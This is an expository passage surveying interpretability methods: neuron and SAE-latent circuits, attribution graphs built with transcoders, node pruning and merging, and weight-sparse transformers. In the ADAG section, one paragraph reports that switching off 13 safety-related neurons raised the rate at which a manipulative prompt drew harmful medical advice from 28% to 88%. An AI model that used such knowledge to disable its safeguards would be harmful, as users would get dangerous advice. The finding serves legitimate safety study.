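An MLP's output has the same form as the output of an SAE's decoder, because each hidden neuron adds its own direction, scaled by its activation. Unlike an SAE's reconstruction, this sum is exact, so it needs no error term. A hidden neuron that promotes plural verbs may slightly change nearly every entry of the output. A circuit of hidden neurons can represent that contribution with one node, while a circuit of output entries may need thousands.

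In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test in Llama 3.1 8B, comparing hidden neurons with MLP output entries and with SAE latents from Llama Scope, a public collection for that family of models. Using integrated gradients, they found that circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries, but somewhat larger than circuits of latents. They suggest that the nonlinear function encourages the network to align features with individual hidden neurons; nothing similar aligns features with output entries.

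Their second change was the attribution method, RelP. It works like other attribution scores, except that it calculates the gradient as if parts of the network were fixed. For example, Llama's hidden neurons use the function $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. This function reaches its minimum of about $-0.28$ at $x=-1.28$, so its gradient there is zero. An ordinary attribution score would also be zero, even though setting $x$ to zero changes the value by 0.28. RelP holds $\sigma(x)$ at 0.22, which makes the gradient 0.22 and the score $-1.28\times0.22=-0.28$, matching the size of that change. It also holds attention weights and the normalisation divisor constant.

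Where the network multiplies two activations, RelP halves the gradient. For the product $2\times3=6$, activation times gradient gives each factor a score of 6, so the scores add up to 12. Halving the gradient makes them add up to 6, the value of the product. The final tests run on the original network, so these simplifications affect only which neurons are selected for the circuit.

Integrated gradients would also handle the example with $\sigma$, but the version that Arora and colleagues used needs ten backward passes, while RelP needs one. With RelP, about 200 hidden neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all the behaviour. The abstract's figure of about $10^2$ neurons is best read as an order of magnitude. RelP improved the latent circuits less. It helped slightly with SAEs for MLP outputs and not at all with SAEs for the residual stream.

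| Model | Nodes | Attribution method | Circuit size | Behaviour reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Latents and error terms | Integrated gradients | 100 | more than half |
| Pythia-70M | Output entries | Integrated gradients | 1,500 | half |
| Gemma-2-2B | Latents and error terms | Integrated gradients | 500 | more than half |
| Gemma-2-2B | Output entries | Integrated gradients | 50,000 | half |
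| Llama 3.1 8B | Hidden MLP neurons | RelP | 200 | nearly all |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others. It uses a different model and attribution method, and its candidates are only MLP neurons, so the attention layers stay fully active. Marks and colleagues selected nodes from attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream together. The fairest comparison for hidden neurons is therefore with SAEs for MLP outputs in the same model. The two perform about equally there, though a better SAE might outperform the neurons again.

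A small set of neurons can also have many connections. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to about 500,000 possible edges between them, and needed roughly 100,000 of those edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Most of the size advantage that latents had in the first comparison came from comparing them with output entries. Both selection methods rank nodes by their individual scores without checking for redundancy, so 100 latents and 200 neurons are upper limits on the size of the smallest circuits.

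### Latents that behave almost identically

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found such redundancy when they traced agreement in Pythia-70M with their own SAEs. They used three of the four structures above and added a set of longer sentences. They measured the model's preference for singular over plural forms across 367 verbs to avoid latents that matter only for a particular verb.

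Solinsky and Pakhomov first look for latents that separate singular from plural sentences, as measured by Cliff's delta. This is the chance that a random plural sentence gives the latent a higher value than a random singular one, minus the chance that it gives a lower one. A latent reaches the cut-off of 0.7 if, for example, its value is higher in 85% of pairs and lower in 15%. They then use a gradient to pick out promising candidates, and test these by swapping a latent's value between the two sentences of a pair. The latent's strength is the share of the difference in verb preference that the swap produces. If the preference is −2 for the plural sentence and 2 for the singular one, a swap that moves the plural sentence to −1 has a strength of 0.25. They keep latents with a strength above 0.2 in either direction.

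Both the causal test and the test of natural values were necessary. Raising one latent's value after a relative clause strongly promotes plural verbs. But in normal operation its value there depends on the noun inside the clause, so the model doesn't use it to make the later verb agree with the main subject. Gradients alone were also unreliable. In phrases such as "The man in the park", they identified three latents for plural nouns. For nouns inside a relative clause, they identified only one of the three, although full interventions showed that the other two also had strong effects there.

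Some of the surviving latents seemed to be duplicates. Latents 134 and 829 in the first MLP layer both respond to plural nouns, and their connections to later latents were nearly identical in every circuit. Latents 966 and 993 in the last attention layer both promote plural verbs and were consistently active together. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that the SAEs wrongly split single features, which greatly complicated their diagrams. They drew latents with mostly the same connections in one box, which simplifies the diagrams but leaves the circuits unchanged.

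They had no procedure for deciding which latents to remove. A small angle between two decoder directions isn't enough to justify removing one, because the nonlinear functions in an MLP layer might still respond to them differently. They would need a way to tell from the layer's weights whether it does. They could also ablate each latent alone and together with the other and compare the effects, as in the classical test of what a candidate adds to a set, but this would take more work.

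Other number latents overlap without being duplicates. In Pythia's embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, eight latents passed the threshold for sentences with a relative clause. One responds more strongly to plural words for people, such as "farmers" and "voters", and another to plural words for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks". The latents' individual strengths for turning a plural sentence singular were 0.64, 0.55, 0.53, 0.53, 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. A strength of 1 means a complete switch, but these add up to 3.60, so they can't be eight separate contributions. This is probably because the latents' directions overlap, so changing the activation along one also changes it along the others.

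The reverse swaps were much weaker, from 0.03 to 0.21. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that Pythia marks plural nouns and treats singular as the default. An AND gate would produce a similar asymmetry between removing an input and adding one. Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B also relied mainly on plural latents, but Llama didn't share the asymmetry. Each of these larger models had one dominant number latent and at most two others per structure. Their dictionaries were wider than Pythia's, and wider dictionaries usually split features more, so width alone doesn't explain Pythia's eight latents.

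### SHIFT: a person decides what is relevant

All the selections so far keep whatever influences the output, but Marks and colleagues also considered cases where some of those influences are unwanted. Their method, SHIFT, finds a circuit for a classifier, has a person interpret each latent in it, and ablates those irrelevant to the intended task.

Marks and colleagues tested the method on a linear probe trained on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the probe could succeed by detecting gender. Its circuit had 67 latents. For each latent, they examined the texts that activated it and the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 latents irrelevant, including one that responds to words about women and promotes "husband" and "née". They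 kept latents such as one for "nurse" and "RN".

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often its answer matched the person's gender instead of the profession, so 50% means no dependence on gender. The last column shows its accuracy on the worst-scoring group, such as male nurses.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
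|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 latents ablated, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT used no labels that could separate gender from profession, but it matched the automatic selection of 55 latents on overall accuracy and had higher accuracy on the worst group. Retraining brought its performance close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

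Removing the influence of gender, like removing a concept from an image, may require ablating latents that are near-copies of each other. SHIFT can do this because a person judges each latent by its meaning, regardless of whether another latent already covers that meaning.

The test favoured the method because gender is easy to recognise in example texts, and the people judging the latents had designed the experiment and knew which bias to expect. Someone looking for an unknown bias in a larger model might have to judge thousands of latents with less obvious meanings. The method also can't remove bias in the error terms, because nobody can interpret those.

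SHIFT depends more on interpretable units than on a small circuit. In a separate survey, machine-learning researchers rated the interpretability of units from 0 to 100. Latents with large effects on the profession classifier averaged 81.5, and the corresponding neurons averaged 36.0. Marks and colleagues abandoned a neuron version of SHIFT because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. But those neurons were again entries of output vectors, so neither the ratings nor the table shows how well a person could do with an MLP's hidden neurons.

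## The Dallas–Austin graph: pruning nodes and merging the rest

While the agreement circuits describe what a model does on average over many sentences, an attribution graph describes how it produces one token on one prompt. The best-known example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A model could produce this answer by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by using a memorised direct link between Dallas and Austin.

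Anthropic published the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. For the Dallas prompt, the graphs show the two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

### Transcoders

SAE latents are awkward nodes for such a graph. MLP layers with nonlinear functions lie between a "Dallas" latent in one layer and a "Texas" latent in a later one, so the first latent's effect on the second depends on everything else in the activation. A transcoder avoids this by imitating an MLP layer instead of reconstructing an activation. Its encoder and decoder have the same form as an SAE's, but it takes the layer's input $x$ and produces a prediction $\hat y$ of the layer's output. Each latent reads one direction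 from the residual stream and writes another, so replacing the MLP layer with a transcoder makes the connections between latents explicit. Transcoders seem to be at least as accurate as SAEs. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trained transcoders and SAEs of the same design on an image generator, and the transcoders did as well or slightly better at the same sparsity.

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same latent tends to reappear in layer after layer. In many models the residual stream grows as it passes through the network, so early information fades relative to the rest unless later layers write it again. Ameisen and colleagues' answer is the cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

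$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Because of the sum, a layer-1 latent can contribute directly to layer 10, so layer 10 needs no copy of it.

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up only of Copenhagen latents. A cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with latents in layer 1. In a pair of graphs for the same analogy, the average path from prompt to answer was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

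However, some of the structure that disappears may be real. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other over several layers. If the model itself does this, the shorter graph misrepresents its mechanism.

### Building the graph

A transcoder only approximates the model. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents. When it replaced all the MLP layers, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the prompts on which the model was most confident.

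They therefore adjust the replacement for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and token, similar to the error terms in SAE circuits, and fix the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the real run. The adjusted version exactly reproduces the model's output on that prompt.

The graph's nodes are the active latents at each token position, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the most likely next tokens. The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ is

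$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is how strongly $t$ responds to what $s$ writes. If a "Dallas" latent has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" latent is 2, the edge is 8. With attention and normalisation fixed, the edges into a latent add up to its input before the threshold. One backward pass from a node gives all its incoming edges.

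The method holds attention patterns fixed, so its graphs don't explain them. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph links the answer to the earlier "Sally" but not to the earlier "Aunt", whose match with the final "Aunt" explains why the model attends to "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this gap made the graph essentially useless.

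### Pruning by influence

Roughly a hundred latents are active on each token, and even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled edges. If $A$ is the matrix of these edges, with targets as rows and sources as columns, then $A^2$ contains the total strength of all two-step paths, $A^3$ that of all three-step paths, and so on. A matrix inverse adds them all up:

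$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I.$$

The row of $B$ for the output token gives each node's influence on the answer. If the graph includes several possible next tokens, the method averages their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

Here is a made-up graph with four nodes: latents for Dallas, Texas and football, and the output "Austin".

| Edge | Weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
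| Dallas → Texas | 8 | 0.8 |
| Football → Texas | 2 | 0.2 |
| Texas → Austin | 5 | 0.5 |
| Dallas → Austin | 3 | 0.3 |
| Football → Austin | −2 | 0.2 |

Texas has an influence of 0.5. Dallas has 0.3 directly and $0.8\times0.5=0.4$ through Texas, or 0.7 in total. Football has $0.2+0.2\times0.5=0.3$. Texas would have ranked above Dallas if we had counted only direct edges.

By default, the method keeps the most influential nodes until they cover 80% of the total influence. Dallas and Texas together have 1.2 of the 1.5, exactly 80%, so the method removes football. It then rescales the remaining edges, multiplies each one by the influence of its target, and keeps the edges that cover 98% of the new total. All three remaining edges stay, because even the weakest accounts for 23% of that total.

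To measure the loss, Ameisen and colleagues compute a completeness score, which is unrelated to the completeness test for the name circuit. It is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from other nodes in the graph rather than from errors, with influential nodes counting for more. Pruned nodes count as errors. In the example, Austin and Texas each keep 80% of their input, so the score is 0.80. For a prompt that asks the model to finish an acronym, the scores were:

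| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 nodes in the table lowers the score by 0.04, while removing the last 28 lowers it by 0.12. Ameisen and colleagues chose the default thresholds by hand to keep graphs readable. These thresholds typically reduce the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while lowering completeness by about 20%.

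The same thresholds shrank Mazur and colleagues' image-generation graphs much less, by a factor of about 2.4 for nodes and 10 for edges. The team had already merged each latent's appearances at different positions in the image, which cut a typical graph from about 10,000 nodes to fewer than 1,000.

The completeness score comes from the graph's own weights, so it can't show whether the model would still answer "Austin" with only the selected nodes. As a separate check, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts. Influence predicted the effect on the output better than direct edges or activations did. For pairs of latents, the rank correlation between influence and the effect of ablation was 0.72.

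Influence pruning doesn't account for redundancy. Suppose the dictionary in the example has five near-identical Texas latents, each with an edge of 1 to Austin, instead of one with an edge of 5. Each has an influence of 0.1, so football ranks above them all with 0.3. The 80% rule would keep Dallas, football and any two of the five Texas latents. The graph would have more nodes than before but show less of the route through Texas.

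### Merging instead of deleting

Minimum redundancy maximum relevance would penalise the extra Texas latents for overlapping with the first. Ameisen and colleagues instead combine latents with similar roles into one supernode. This keeps their joint contribution, which deleting all but one would lose. Solinsky and Pakhomov similarly drew duplicate number latents in one box.

Which latents belong in the same supernode depends on the prompt. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three latents respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. They form one supernode because only the word's first letter matters here and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. The differences between them could matter on another prompt.

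Grouping latents can also partly compensate for feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. A "say during" supernode can therefore be a useful label on every prompt even though its members change, but those changes make it hard to tell whether the mechanism is the same each time.

They group latents by hand, based on the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote and their edges in the graph. They also tried clustering the latents by decoder direction and by graph edges, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

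The researchers usually test a supernode by multiplying the activation of every latent in it by −1 and recording what happens to the other supernodes and the output. On "36+59=", Haiku normally answers 95. When they reversed the supernode for a first number ending in 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. But when they reversed the supernode for a second number ending in 9, it answered 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning.

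These tests are less demanding than they look. Because attention stays fixed, the experiment almost automatically confirms a direct edge between two latents, so only effects further along the chain are informative. Ameisen and colleagues also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect for each supernode. The result also depends on how many latents a supernode contains. In the acronym graph, "say _A" has one latent and "say D_" has six, and reversing "say _A" barely changed the output until the factor reached −5.

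### Three automatic ways to group nodes

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. In 2026, researchers proposed several ways to automate the grouping, which differ mainly in how they define similarity between nodes.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, compare nodes by what they do on the prompts under study. Their nodes are hidden MLP neurons, as in the earlier neuron-basis circuits. Each neuron gets an attribution profile with two parts: how much each prompt token contributes to its activation, and how much the neuron contributes to the score of each likely next token. For each prompt, they compute the cosine similarity of two neurons' input profiles, $u$, and of their output profiles, $v$. They set negative values to zero and take the harmonic mean:

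$$\frac{2uv}{u+v}.$$

If two neurons both respond to "Dallas", with $u=1$, but push the answer in somewhat opposite directions, with $v=-0.2$, the ordinary mean would be 0.4. The harmonic mean is zero, so the two are unlikely to be grouped together. ADAG averages these values over prompts and passes them to a standard clustering algorithm, and the researcher chooses the number of groups.

With 64 groups on questions about state capitals, 0.0% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite output effects, compared with 10.3% for k-means, a common clustering method. The groups were not very distinct, though. Their silhouette score, which compares similarity within and between groups on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.19 with 64 groups and 0.07 with 16.

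A language model then describes each group, and another model uses the description to predict the profiles. For eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit, the average correlation between predicted and actual input profiles was 0.77 for the model's descriptions and 0.78 for an expert's. For output profiles, it was 0.81 for the model's and 0.65 for the expert's. The model had an advantage because Arora and colleagues used the same score to choose the best of its 20 descriptions for each group.

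They also tested the groups by switching them off. Llama 3.1 8B normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas prompt. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group for capital cities made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%, as expected if the model had identified the state but not its capital. Most other groups had little effect on the top answers when switched off alone.

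In a second study, they traced a prompt that can trick the same model into giving harmful medical advice. The prompt succeeded in 28% of unmodified runs and in 88% after they switched off a group of 13 neurons that seemed to redirect such questions towards safety. The share of incoherent answers also rose, from 5% to 21%, so these neurons probably have other functions too.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) compares latents by the contexts in which they are active rather than by their effects. It represents each latent by the tokens on which it is most active, weighted by how strongly it activates on each. Each token is a point whose coordinates are the model's activations at every layer, so latents from different layers can be compared. The distance between two latents is the least work needed to move one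 latent's weights onto the other's.

Suppose one latent has 60% of its weight on "Dallas" and 40% on "Houston", and another has the reverse. Moving 20% of the first latent's weight from "Dallas" to "Houston" makes the two latents match, so if the points for the two cities are 0.5 apart, the distance between the latents is 0.1. A latent for Canadian cities would be further away because all of its weight would have to move a long way. Two latents can be close if they are active on similar tokens, even if the tokens aren't the same, and multiplying a latent's activations by a constant doesn't change its distance from other latents.

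They tested the groups on 200 circuits. A language model described half of a group's members, then tried to pick out the other half from a mix that included members of other groups. The table shows its accuracy for circuits of 50 nodes in 5 groups and circuits of 200 nodes in 20 groups.

| Measure of similarity | Gemma-2-2B, 50 nodes | Gemma-2-2B, 200 nodes | GPT-2, 50 nodes | GPT-2, 200 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
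| Optimal transport | 0.605 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 0.737 |
| Cosine of decoder directions | 0.519 | 0.552 | 0.690 | 0.718 |
| Distance between decoder directions | 0.549 | 0.620 | 0.557 | 0.720 |
| Language model's judgement | 0.582 | – | 0.654 | – |

Optimal transport has a clear advantage over cosine similarity in Gemma but little or none in GPT-2. The larger circuits didn't fit into the language model's context window. On the Dallas prompt, optimal transport produced groups similar to a published manual annotation, but Cao and colleagues judged the similarity by eye from the two diagrams. Their accuracy test shows that members of a group share a recognisable meaning. This is weaker evidence that the members do the same job than ADAG's interventions provide.

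Patel and colleagues use the simplest measure of whether nodes belong together, a language model's judgment. They built graphs for Gemma-2-2B with per-layer transcoders, using Anthropic's open-source circuit-tracing library. GPT-5 mini describes each latent from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential latents into groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or drops groups. It has the prompt throughout, so it can merge several southern states while leaving Texas separate. A graph of 40 to 80 latents costs about 5 cents, and one of 585 costs about 60 cents.

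On 15 graphs with human annotations, a language model received the description of a group and had to pick out the only one of ten latents that belonged to it. It succeeded 80.8% of the time for automatic groups of about the same size as the human ones, and 66.6% for the human ones. But this test favours the pipeline because it identifies latents by the kind of written descriptions that the pipeline uses to form its groups. When the task was to recognise texts that activate a group's members, the scores were 81.7% for the automatic groups and 81.8% for the human ones.

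The first score rose to 93.4% when the pipeline could choose from every latent in the graph, which raised the average group size from 4 latents to 26. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean the larger groups are better. The nine wrong options come from latents that the pipeline left ungrouped, and these become easier to rule out as it groups more of the relevant latents. The test also can't detect when two groups should be merged or one should be split.

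The strongest result comes from 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate place in 97 of them, even though pruning had kept only 40% of the influence. In two of the other three, the pipeline missed latents that were there, and in the third the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing the intermediate supernode lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activation raised it.

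These evaluations use different models, nodes and scores, so they don't show which method is best. The methods would also group some nodes differently. Ameisen and colleagues put a latent that is more active on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan" into a Michael Jordan supernode, because it served the same purpose on their prompt as the supernode's other members. Grouping by attribution profile could put it there too, but grouping by strongest contexts probably would not. Two neurons that respond to the same mentions of Texas, one promoting "Austin" and one suppressing it, would look alike when compared by context but have opposite attribution profiles.

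### What a merged node can hide

Opposite effects can cancel inside a supernode. If one member adds 3 to the score of "Austin" and another subtracts 2, the group appears to add only 1, so ablating it makes both members look unimportant. ADAG guards against this within its profiles. Mazur and colleagues warn of the same problem when they merge one latent's appearances across an image, because the latent may promote a target at one position and inhibit it at another.

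A successful intervention on a group also doesn't show that every member matters. If one of six latents produces the whole effect, reversing all six gives the same result as reversing that one. Testing each latent separately would reveal this, but self-repair and duplicates could make each one look dispensable.

Merging can also remove the steps of a calculation. Patel and colleagues tried their pipeline on arithmetic and found its labels too coarse to capture the known structure. For 36+59, that structure includes separate latents for the approximate size of the sum, for a 6 and a 9 in the last digits, and for sums ending in 5. A single "addition" supernode would be accurate but would explain almost nothing about how the model reaches 95.

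The completeness scores don't measure any of these losses, because they describe the pruned graph before merging. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their final diagrams explain, since the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as latents that recognise a maths problem. A default graph with a score of 0.70 can therefore become a diagram of a dozen boxes that accounts for much less.

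## Networks trained or decomposed so that small circuits exist

The methods so far search for small circuits in networks that weren't trained to have them. If a network spreads a behaviour over thousands of components, even a perfect selection method can't return a small faithful set. One approach is to train a different kind of network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which nearly all the weights are zero. Another approach, parameter decomposition, splits the weights of an already trained network into parts, with the aim that the network needs only a few of them for any one input.

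### Training with most weights at zero

A neuron with only a few nonzero weights can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. Gao and colleagues started with a dense model, in which almost every weight is nonzero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

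The models are small transformers trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested.

Their nodes are much smaller than attention heads. A node is one neuron, one entry of a head's query, key or value, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one entry and writes one entry therefore counts as three nodes and two edges.

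To find a circuit, they learn a mask over the nodes, much as other methods learn masks over edges. Each node has a parameter $\tau_i$. The node stays if $\tau_i$ is positive, and otherwise its average over the training data replaces it. Training the mask minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda k,$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes kept. A final search adjusts $k$ until the circuit just meets a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. Before measuring the loss, they also rescale and shift the circuit's output scores, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

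They use averages instead of resampling from a paired prompt. For example, in a task about tracking a variable's type, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so resampling would not detect the part of the circuit that copies the name.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Part of this gap may arise because Gao and colleagues mainly count edges. In a dense model, ten selected entries that feed into ten selected neurons add 100 edges, because every weight between them is nonzero. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted nodes instead, in two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, ending a sentence with a question mark or a full stop, only two of the three sparse models had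 smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be interpreted individually, unlike the weights of dense models.

At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser worsens the model's predictions. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improves its predictions and makes its circuits smaller, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, for both training and use. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying dense blocks of numbers and handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse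 models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

### The circuit that closes a quotation mark

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In this task, the string opens with one of two tokens, `("` or `('`, and the model has to close it with the matching mark. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, a "quote detector" neuron is positive on both opening tokens. A "quote type" neuron is positive on `("` and negative on `('`. Each writes its result to the residual stream.
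2. In layer 10, an attention head reads the detector into one entry of its key and the quote type into one entry of its value.
3. At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant. The attention score is the query times the key, so it is highest at the opening quotation mark.
4. The head copies the value from there. A positive value favours a double quotation mark and a negative one favours a single mark.

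Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the query is 10 and the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at 49 other tokens. The opening mark then gets $e^{10}/(e^{10}+49)$, or 99.8%, of the attention. If the quote type is 1 or −1 at that mark and 0 elsewhere, the head's output is almost exactly 1 or −1.

To check that the query is constant, Gao and colleagues held it fixed on ordinary code, and the model's loss hardly changed. The two neurons, the key entry and the value entry have 41 edges in the whole model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Because there are so few connections, the researchers are optimistic that someone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

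The circuit for nested lists is less tidy. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. A nested list with 2 open brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, but with 40 tokens the average falls to 0.05, lower than the 0.1 for a flat list with 1 open bracket among 10. As this explanation predicts, the full model started to close long nested lists with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues also got it to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list.

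The learned mask also kept a near-duplicate in this circuit, where two consecutive attention layers write strongly correlated signals to the same entry of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues removed the later signal by hand and scaled up the earlier one to compensate. To justify this, they replaced the later signal with a linear function of the earlier one in the full model. The loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the later signal to zero, so most of the later signal's contribution was redundant. They warn that the same step, used carelessly, could merge nodes that do different things. Their simplified diagram of the circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it omits 11 attention entries and 48 neurons.

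### Does a dense model work the same way?

A circuit in a sparse model explains a network that few people would want to use for any other purpose. A dense model may close quotation marks by a different mechanism, and the pressure towards sparsity could cause the difference.

Gao and colleagues reply that circuits may follow common patterns in sparse and dense models. As preliminary evidence, they show that both kinds of model tend to predict the same tokens poorly, with a correlation about as high as between two dense models trained from different random seeds. This is weak evidence about mechanisms, because some text is hard to predict by any method. The long-list error, which also appeared in dense models of similar capability, is more specific evidence, although other mechanisms might also weaken on long lists.

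They also tried to tie a sparse model to a particular dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. The training loss penalises translation errors. They also ran the first layers of one model, translated the activation, ran the remaining layers of the other model, and penalised any difference from the dense model's output. With $L$ layers there are $2^L$ ways to mix the two models, so they trained only on mixtures with a single switch.

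To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues gave both models a double-quoted string. They calculated how one quote-type node in the sparse model would change if the string were single-quoted. They then translated this change and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a smaller effect.

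These two hand-picked edits show that the bridge can locate information about the quote type that the dense model uses, but not that the dense model finds and copies this information through the same steps as the sparse circuit. Gao and colleagues present the bridges as preliminary. They suggest building a series of sparse models up to the capability of GPT-3 to learn which patterns to look for, or bridging a large model only on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception.

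### Is the pruned circuit the model's own?

Drori's results raise a problem even if the goal is only to explain sparse models. One task was to complete sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach, he" with the right pronoun. Drori then changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, which made the task nonsense. Pruning still found a circuit that gave the "right" answer more than 95% of the time, with about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task. Pruning can therefore achieve a low loss with few nodes through its choice of what to delete.

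Components of circuits for sensible tasks also behaved differently than in the intact model. In one pronoun circuit, a head attended equally to every token, but in the intact model it attended strongly to the name. Another node was active on male names in the intact model but on female names after pruning.

In a version of the name task, the pronoun had to match the first person mentioned, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned only on sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second person. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits used this shortcut. Those circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the original model was right on 81% of such sentences.

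Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The experiments also used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits. Drori suspects that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones, with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues have some evidence that their bracket circuit avoids this problem, because it correctly predicted errors in the unpruned model. But they concede that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which each deleted node may take any value it has on real text.

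In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher working on parameter decomposition describes the same problem. Someone who deletes many nodes at once can get almost any result by choosing important nodes whose effects cancel. The researcher recommends deleting subsets of the discarded nodes, chosen at random or to do damage, instead of always deleting all of them.

### Splitting the weights of an existing network

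Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and looks for components $P_1,\dots,P_C$ that add up to it. The faithfulness loss is the average squared difference between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}=\frac{1}{N}\Big\|\theta-\sum_c P_c\Big\|^2,$$

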